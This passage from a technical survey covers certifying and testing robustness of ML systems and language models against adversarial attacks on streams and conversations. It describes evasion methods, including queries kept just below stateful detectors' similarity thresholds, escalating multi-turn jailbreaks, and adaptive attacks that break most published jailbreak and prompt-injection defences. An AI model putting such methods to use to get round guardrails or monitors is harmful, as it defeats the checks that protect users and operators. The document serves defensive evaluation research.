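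Researchers have built more practical versions of this memory, usually called stateful defences. They target an attacker who doesn't have the model's weights and finds a perturbation by sending many slightly different versions of one input. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes one defence that compares compressed versions of queries and can use account details to link them. Another, Blacklight, computes short fingerprints from overlapping pieces of each query and looks for matches in a global database. Either could catch the repeated input in a test-set attack, but probably not the search for an input to repeat, because the attacker's queries during the search are no more alike than anyone else's.

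According to the same paper, some known attacks bypass Blacklight. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that an adaptive attacker can adjust the direction and size of changes to keep successive queries just below the similarity threshold. It also criticises the usual practice of comparing each new query with every stored one separately, because harmless queries sometimes look alike. The number of false alarms grows with the database. If two unrelated queries match by chance once in a million comparisons, a query compared with a million stored ones has a 63% chance of at least one false match.

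Near-duplicate inputs are normal on a stream. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* gives the example of stills from a security camera, which existing defences may flag as an attack. Loosening the threshold to let them through also gives the attacker more room to vary an input already known to cause an error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar et al., 2023) studies this trade-off between detection and false alarms, and proves upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures. A certificate would need a lower limit, which is a share of attacks that the defence is sure to catch.

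### Models that keep changing

Goodfellow believes that any fixed model will eventually fail, so a model's decisions have to keep changing after deployment. Suppose the model still errs on 2% of natural inputs, but each new version's mistakes are unrelated to the last one's. If the operator replaces the model every 50 queries, it errs on an average of 38% of the attacker's queries. Replacing it every ten queries lowers this rate to 10%, and keeping the rate below 5% requires a new version every four queries. Real models trained on similar data share many of their mistakes, so replacing them would help less.

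Certification is also harder when a model keeps updating its weights. Engineers can evaluate a fixed model before they deploy it, but Goodfellow concedes that nobody can yet verify that a training procedure will keep producing reliable updates. A certificate computed for one set of weights doesn't apply to the next, and a model that learns from the stream is vulnerable to poisoning.

A changing model also has to stay accurate, so it can't move its decision boundary far from the true one. Goodfellow suggests abstaining on inputs near the boundary and asking people to label suspicious ones. He hopes that unpredictable updates would soon make even an attacker's complete knowledge of the model out of date. He expects a working defence to need several of these measures at once, but his article contains no experiments.

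### Reducing errors overall

A year earlier, Gilmer and colleagues instead recommended treating any increase in ordinary test error as a loss of security, and measuring progress by the error rate on natural and randomly transformed inputs. In their view, a classifier that makes mistakes over more of the input space should only be easier to attack.

They support this with an experiment on a digit classifier that was then the best at resisting small perturbations. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image often caused an error, and the median number of queries needed was six. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model. Better accuracy on altered images would reduce this weakness, but a defence against small perturbations does not.

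Goodfellow, a coauthor of the paper, disagreed in a separate subsection. He argues that an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, carry over from one model to another, and can be repeated, and that their volume usually doesn't matter. One well-known attack computes a single perturbation for each image from the model's gradient. The inputs it can produce have zero total volume, yet they fool most undefended models. He also suggests choosing between models according to how often attackers are likely to be present. In one comparison, a model trained for robustness was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. In a later article, he adds that reducing the number of errors only makes an attacker search longer.

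Which position is right depends on the product of r and m. If rm is well below 1, the attacker will probably run out of queries before finding a mistake. The average error rate under attack is then about rm/2, so halving r halves the damage. The guarded entrance may be such a case, provided the attacker can't test the system elsewhere. If rm is large, halving r has almost no effect. In Goodfellow's example, reducing r from 2% to 1% lowers the error rate under attack from 99.5% to 99%.

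Gilmer and colleagues themselves cite an artificial data set on which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model's error rate was below one in 100 million. The attacker could search beyond natural inputs, so the error rate on those inputs did not indicate how long the search would take.

### Certificates for conversations

Language models usually choose their words at random, with fixed probabilities for a given prompt. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer with probability q, an attacker who keeps resending it succeeds after 1/q attempts on average. If none of 1,000 sampled answers is harmful, the 99% confidence interval for q runs from 0 to about 0.53%, or one harmful answer in 190. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model towards harmful answers to obtain a rigorous lower limit on q that is above zero.

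In a conversation, the attacker can also read each answer before writing the next message. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies the risk of harmful answers over a chosen distribution of conversations. The procedure, described in *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), starts with a graph of questions that invite harmful answers, where edges connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph, with no question repeated, supplies the user's side of one conversation. The model fails if any of its answers is harmful. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the number of failures among independently drawn paths to compute an interval that contains the true failure probability with, say, 95% confidence.

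The lower limit of this interval also holds for the best attacker who chooses her own paths, but the upper limit doesn't. Wang and colleagues report lower limits as high as 70% for the worst model. Anyone with the graph could draw the same random paths, so the best possible attacker succeeds at least that often. Now suppose one path in 1,000 always leads to a harmful answer and the others never do. A sample of 100 conversations would miss that path 90% of the time and give an upper limit of 3.6%. That limit is correct for random paths, since their true rate is 0.1%. But an attacker who tries paths at random needs about 1,000 conversations to find the one that works, and can then repeat it and succeed every time.

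Chaudhary and colleagues regard statistical certificates as the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models, because verifiers that bound a network's output don't scale to them. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead aim for a worst-case guarantee in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. Their attacker sees the state of the conversation before each message, but every message must stay within five character edits of a reference message.

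Let p be the lowest probability, over all safe states and all permitted messages, that the conversation is still safe after one more turn. The probability that it stays safe for k turns is at least pᵏ. This bound holds even against an adaptive attacker, because p covers every safe state she could reach. With p = 0.95, the bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20. *TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler bound that adds up the risks of the individual turns. Each risk has to be an average over the histories that actually lead to that turn, so risks measured in ordinary conversations don't bound the risk in conversations with an attacker.

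Liu and colleagues try to improve on pᵏ by grouping similar conversation states into clusters and certifying each cluster separately. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, which had the highest bounds of the six models they tested. The last column gives the share of conversations that stayed safe under an attack that starts with harmless requests and gradually escalates.

| Turns | pᵏ | Improved bound | Safe under the escalating attack |
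|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |

The improved bound is doubtful. It relies partly on β, the guaranteed probability that the next state is safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. That event includes staying safe, so β can't exceed p, and βᵏ can't improve on pᵏ. But the paper reports β = 0.79 and p = 0.78 for one model. The combined formula also multiplies the cluster bound by a factor of at most 1, so its values can't exceed that bound, yet the reported values are higher at every length tested.

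Even pᵏ is an estimate in these experiments. The theorem needs the worst case over all safe states and permitted messages, and 100 samples per cluster can't rule out a rare state that is much less safe.

Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover the escalating attack, which rewrites whole messages. In their tests, safety under this attack stayed above the bound, but they cite earlier work in which the attack succeeded almost every time within ten turns against commercial models. That success rate would put safety far below 0.32 without contradicting the theorem.

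Developers can also add a guardrail, a separate model that screens messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) presents one that scores the whole session, because each message can look acceptable on its own while the conversation becomes unsafe. Its test conversations came from the same benchmark as its training data, so the results don't show how well the guardrail would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

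*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) provides a certified upper limit on the share of attacks that a guardrail misses, if the calibration attacks are drawn independently from the same source as future attacks. If a guardrail misses 5 of 1,000 such attacks, the 95% upper limit is just over 1%. At the observed miss rate, an attacker drawing from that source would need about 200 attempts on average to find a message that gets through. If the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same message, it will also miss every later copy of that message.

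## Testing the guarantee and reporting it

A certificate gives a lower limit on a system's performance under the worst permitted attack, and an experiment with a real attack gives an upper limit. Suppose a certificate guarantees 61% accuracy and the strongest attack tried leaves the system at 85%. The worst-case accuracy then lies between the two. The bound may be loose, the attack may be weak, or both may be true. If another attack brings accuracy down to 50%, there is a mistake in the proof, the code, the assumptions or the test.

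### When damage exceeds the bound

A single counterexample refutes a certificate that involves no randomness. When a certificate guarantees an average, the tester must first rule out chance as the cause of a shortfall. For example, an agent might succeed in 80% of attacked episodes when the certificate guarantees 82%. Over 500 independent episodes, that shortfall is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily explain. Over 10,000, it is more than five standard errors, which indicates that something is wrong.

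When an attack does more damage than the bound allows, the first thing to check is whether it exceeded its budget or had access to the noise. Testers often fix the random seed so that they can repeat a run. If the attack program uses the same seed to design its changes, it has access to noise that a real attacker could not see, and it can then exceed even a valid bound.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) traces one of the flaws in GloRo's published certifier to the routine that computes Lipschitz constants. Someone who chose a model's initial weights could exploit this flaw, even if the model then went through robust training. An attack on a model with ordinary initial weights might not have revealed it.

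Even correct code may certify a slightly different system from the one in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers bound the output a network would have in exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers, and the rounded result depends on the order of operations. They built networks that detect and exploit such details of the deployment environment, and every verifier tested gave wrong results on them. Attack tests should therefore run on the same hardware and software as the final system.

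### A greedy attack on a sliding window

To test their sliding-window certificate, Kumar and colleagues use an attack that pays only for errors. The average change may never exceed ε, so the attacker can have spent at most jε by step j. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It subtracts what it has already spent from jε to find the available budget.
2. It tries 16 sizes of change to the newest item, from zero up to the whole available budget. For each size, it runs 100 steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that hurts the model most and pulls it back if it goes beyond the limit.
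3. It makes the smallest change that causes a wrong answer. If none does, it leaves the item alone and keeps the budget.

When the model is already wrong, the attacker doesn't have to change anything to cause the error. A second version applies the same rule to whole windows, for attackers who can alter an item again in each window.

Both versions worked well against undefended models, while the smoothed models' accuracy stayed above the certified level. The attack has two weaknesses. It considers only the current answer, although with a window of two the changed item also affects the next one. It also causes an error as soon as the budget allows. Suppose ε = 0.1 and no change within the budget has caused an error on the first nine items. An error on item 10 would require a change of size 1.0, and an error on each of the next five would require 0.3. The greedy attacker uses its whole budget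 on item 10 and can cause only one more error by item 15. An attacker who skipped item 10 could cause errors on all five of the others.

### An attack that waits for a large loss

The attack in the policy smoothing experiments has a total budget for the whole episode, so saving budget for later steps matters more. Lin and colleagues had timed attacks by how strongly an agent preferred one action. Kumar and colleagues instead use the agent's Q-values. Their attacker considers only actions whose estimated value is at least a threshold λ below the best action's. For each of these, she searches for a change to the observation that makes the agent choose it, and stops as soon as the agent would switch. Among the actions she can cause within the remaining budget, she picks the one with the lowest value. If there are none, she leaves the observation unchanged.

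For example, suppose the agent assigns three moves values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, with λ = 0.5. Only the last move is bad enough to be worth causing. If causing it takes a change of 0.3 and the remaining Euclidean budget is 1, the attacker has √(1² − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 left afterwards. A budget of 1 allows eleven such changes in one episode.

The attack also has to account for the agent's memory. It keeps the true recent frames to estimate how harmful an action would be, and the altered frames the agent has stored to predict what the agent will do. Mountain Car has no fixed list of actions, so there the attack replaces the threshold with a penalty on the size of the change, and minimizes the value of the resulting action plus that penalty.

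Kumar and colleagues tried several thresholds for each game and reported the most damaging one at each budget, averaging over 1,000 episodes, or 250 for Mountain Car. Under this attack, undefended agents in Cartpole and one-point Pong earned less than the reward guaranteed with smoothing. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later adapted Lin and colleagues' timing rule to an attacker who interferes with the agent's actions.

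### Weak attack or loose bound?

The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the bound was loose or the attack weak. Their attack on these agents averages the Q-values over 128 noisy copies of the observation and looks for a change to the observation that gives a different action the highest average. But a smoothed agent acts on a single noisy observation, so an attack that succeeds against the average may not change the action the agent takes.

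The one-step game in which their certificate is tight shows how much this attack can miss. The agent succeeds if its noisy reading falls below a cut-off, which happens 90% of the time without an attack. Suppose the network values the right action at 1 and the wrong one at 0 below the cut-off, and the reverse above it. The average then favours the wrong action only if the attacker moves the reading by more than 1.28σ. The attack makes no change if its budget is too small for that, and otherwise stops as soon as it passes 1.28σ.

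| Budget | Success under this attack | Success under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 90% | 61% |
| 1.3σ | 50% | 49% |
| 2σ | 50% | 24% |

The certificate is exact in this game, but at a budget of σ the attack would make it look very loose. The robustness that Kumar and colleagues measured is therefore only weak evidence that the bound is loose. A better attack would lower the probability of the right action as far as the budget allows, whether or not the average changes. Testers can check any attack program on this game before trusting its results elsewhere.

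Stronger attacks can also narrow the gap. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) tests smoothed agents against several, including one that uses an adversary trained with reinforcement learning.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Recent guidance on attack testing comes mostly from work on language models, where defences rarely have certificates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers recommend assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They do not consider a defence secure if an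 attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise recommends optimizing attacks with the defence switched on. For a smoothed system, that means including the noise in the search instead of attacking the bare network and adding noise afterwards. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines attacks on models that operate a web browser separately for each defence, and compares them with attacks transferred from another agent without further search. When a defence raises alarms, the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm. The same rule makes sense for a stream, where an operator may be able to stop the system partway through.

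A good attack can still fail because of poor software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. They gave every attack the same number of passes through the network and kept the best perturbation it found rather than the last. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result of all the attacks combined at every perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, one well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the quantity the attack tries to maximize.

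In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the older problem of small perturbations at least allowed both certificates and strong tests, because it had a clear budget and a clear definition of error. Researchers usually have neither for language models. A certificate for a stream keeps this advantage as long as its budget describes a plausible attacker.

### How much information a long recording contains

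Errors on a stream tend to come in runs, so the usual confidence interval for accuracy is too narrow. The correlation between results determines how much too narrow it is.

Let ρₖ be the correlation between the results of two decisions k steps apart. If the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not drift, the average of N results is about as precise as the average of

N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

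independent ones. *Designing a Satellite Serviced Quantum Network Backbone for Concurrent Global Connectivity* (2026) derives this effective sample size from the variance of the average. If ρ₁ = 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically, so that ρ₂ = 0.81 and so on, the sum is 9 and the divisor is 19. A recording of 10,000 steps is then worth about 526 independent decisions. The table assumes 90% accuracy.

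| Correlation between neighbouring results | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | ±0.6 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 3,333 | ±1.0 |
| 0.9 | 526 | ±2.6 |
| 0.99 | about 50 | ±8.3 |

In a simple model of the third row, the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous answer was wrong. The 1,000 errors then come in about 90 bursts averaging 11 errors each, so the tester has effectively observed about 90 incidents.

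The tester also has to estimate the correlations. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), written for fluid simulations, first removes the part of the recording made before the process settled. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) sets negative correlation estimates to zero, since they are often noise and would make the result look more precise than it is. The same paper describes the estimated sample size as a heuristic, not a proved confidence bound. The estimate is good enough for an experiment's error bar, but a certificate needs either a proved limit on the dependence or samples that are independent by design.

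### Blocks, episodes and clean runs

A tester can avoid estimating each correlation by cutting the recording into long blocks and treating the block averages as the samples. *A Comparison of Methods for Computing Autocorrelation Time* (2010) uses n^{1/3} blocks of n^{2/3} steps, or about 21 blocks of 470 steps for a recording of 10,000 steps. In the example with correlation 0.9, neighbouring blocks are almost independent, and the interval is about ±2.7 points. The method fails if something takes longer than a block to change, such as who is at home or the attacker's remaining budget.

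Testing on separate episodes solves this problem. The system's memory, the noise and the attacker's budget all reset for each episode, and each episode gives one number, so the usual confidence interval applies however strongly the steps within an episode depend on one another. The attacker may train beforehand, but the tester should then fix the attacker's strategy, because the episodes are no longer independent if the attacker keeps learning from one to the next.

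A smoothing certificate can be calculated from episodes without an attacker, because the theorem already covers every attack within the budget. Episodes with an attacker are used only to check the code. The attack-free episodes must resemble real use, because the theorem does not cover changes in the users or the surroundings.

Dependence within an episode need not lower the confidence level. For their Cartpole certificate, Kumar and colleagues estimate the probability that the pole is still up at each of 200 closely related steps. They allow each estimate a 0.025% chance of error, so the overall chance of error is at most 5%.

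For a sliding-window certificate, the clean accuracy often comes from one long recording. If it is 90% over 10,000 results, with w = 2 and an average change of 0.1σ, the guarantee for that recording is 82%. To make a claim about future streams, the engineer must also subtract the sampling error. This lowers the guarantee to 81% if the results are independent, or to 79% if consecutive results have a correlation of 0.9.

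### What a report must state

The report should first identify the system that the certificate covers. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) computes certificates for smoothed versions of its agents but deploys the agents without smoothing, because smoothing lowers their success rate to about 65% even without an attack. The paper states this and treats the certificate only as a check on how smoothly the agents respond, but someone who saw only the graph of certified results could easily assume that it applied to the deployed agents. The report should also identify the version tested. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update language models without announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell which version a test refers to.

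The table shows a completed report for the smart speaker, with invented test results. The guarantee comes from policy smoothing. A false order is one the owner did not give.

| Entry | The smart speaker |
|---|---|
| System | One fixed set of weights, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 added once to every sound sample on arrival |
| Memory length | 50 slices before it wakes, then the whole conversation |
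| Feedback | Yes, both the owner and the attacker can respond to what it says |
| Attacker's knowledge | The weights, all earlier sound, noise and outputs, but not the noise on the current slice |
| Finality | The attacker can alter each slice once, before the noise goes on |
| Budget and unit | A total Euclidean norm of 0.1 per conversation, with sound samples on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Quantity guaranteed | A probability of at least 90% that a conversation contains no false order |
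| Stream length | One minute, or 3,000 slices |
| Confidence level | 95%, from 1,000 independent conversations without an attacker, 995 of them with no false order |
| Strongest attack tried | 97% of 300 further conversations had no false order |

Readers can check the guarantee from these entries. With 995 successes in 1,000 trials, the lower limit on the clean probability is 98.9%, and an attack budget of one σ lowers that limit to 90%. The true probability of success under the worst attack is probably between 90% and about 97%.

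A buyer can also see from the entries how little the guarantee covers. At 16,000 samples a second, an added sound that changes each sample by 0.01 for one second has a norm of about 1.3, or 13 times the budget. The certificate therefore applies only to very faint sounds, which a buyer could not learn from the 90% figure alone. The buyer also needs to know the stream length, because if the attacker gets a new budget for every conversation and each one starts afresh, the guaranteed chance of ten conversations in a row without a false order is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.
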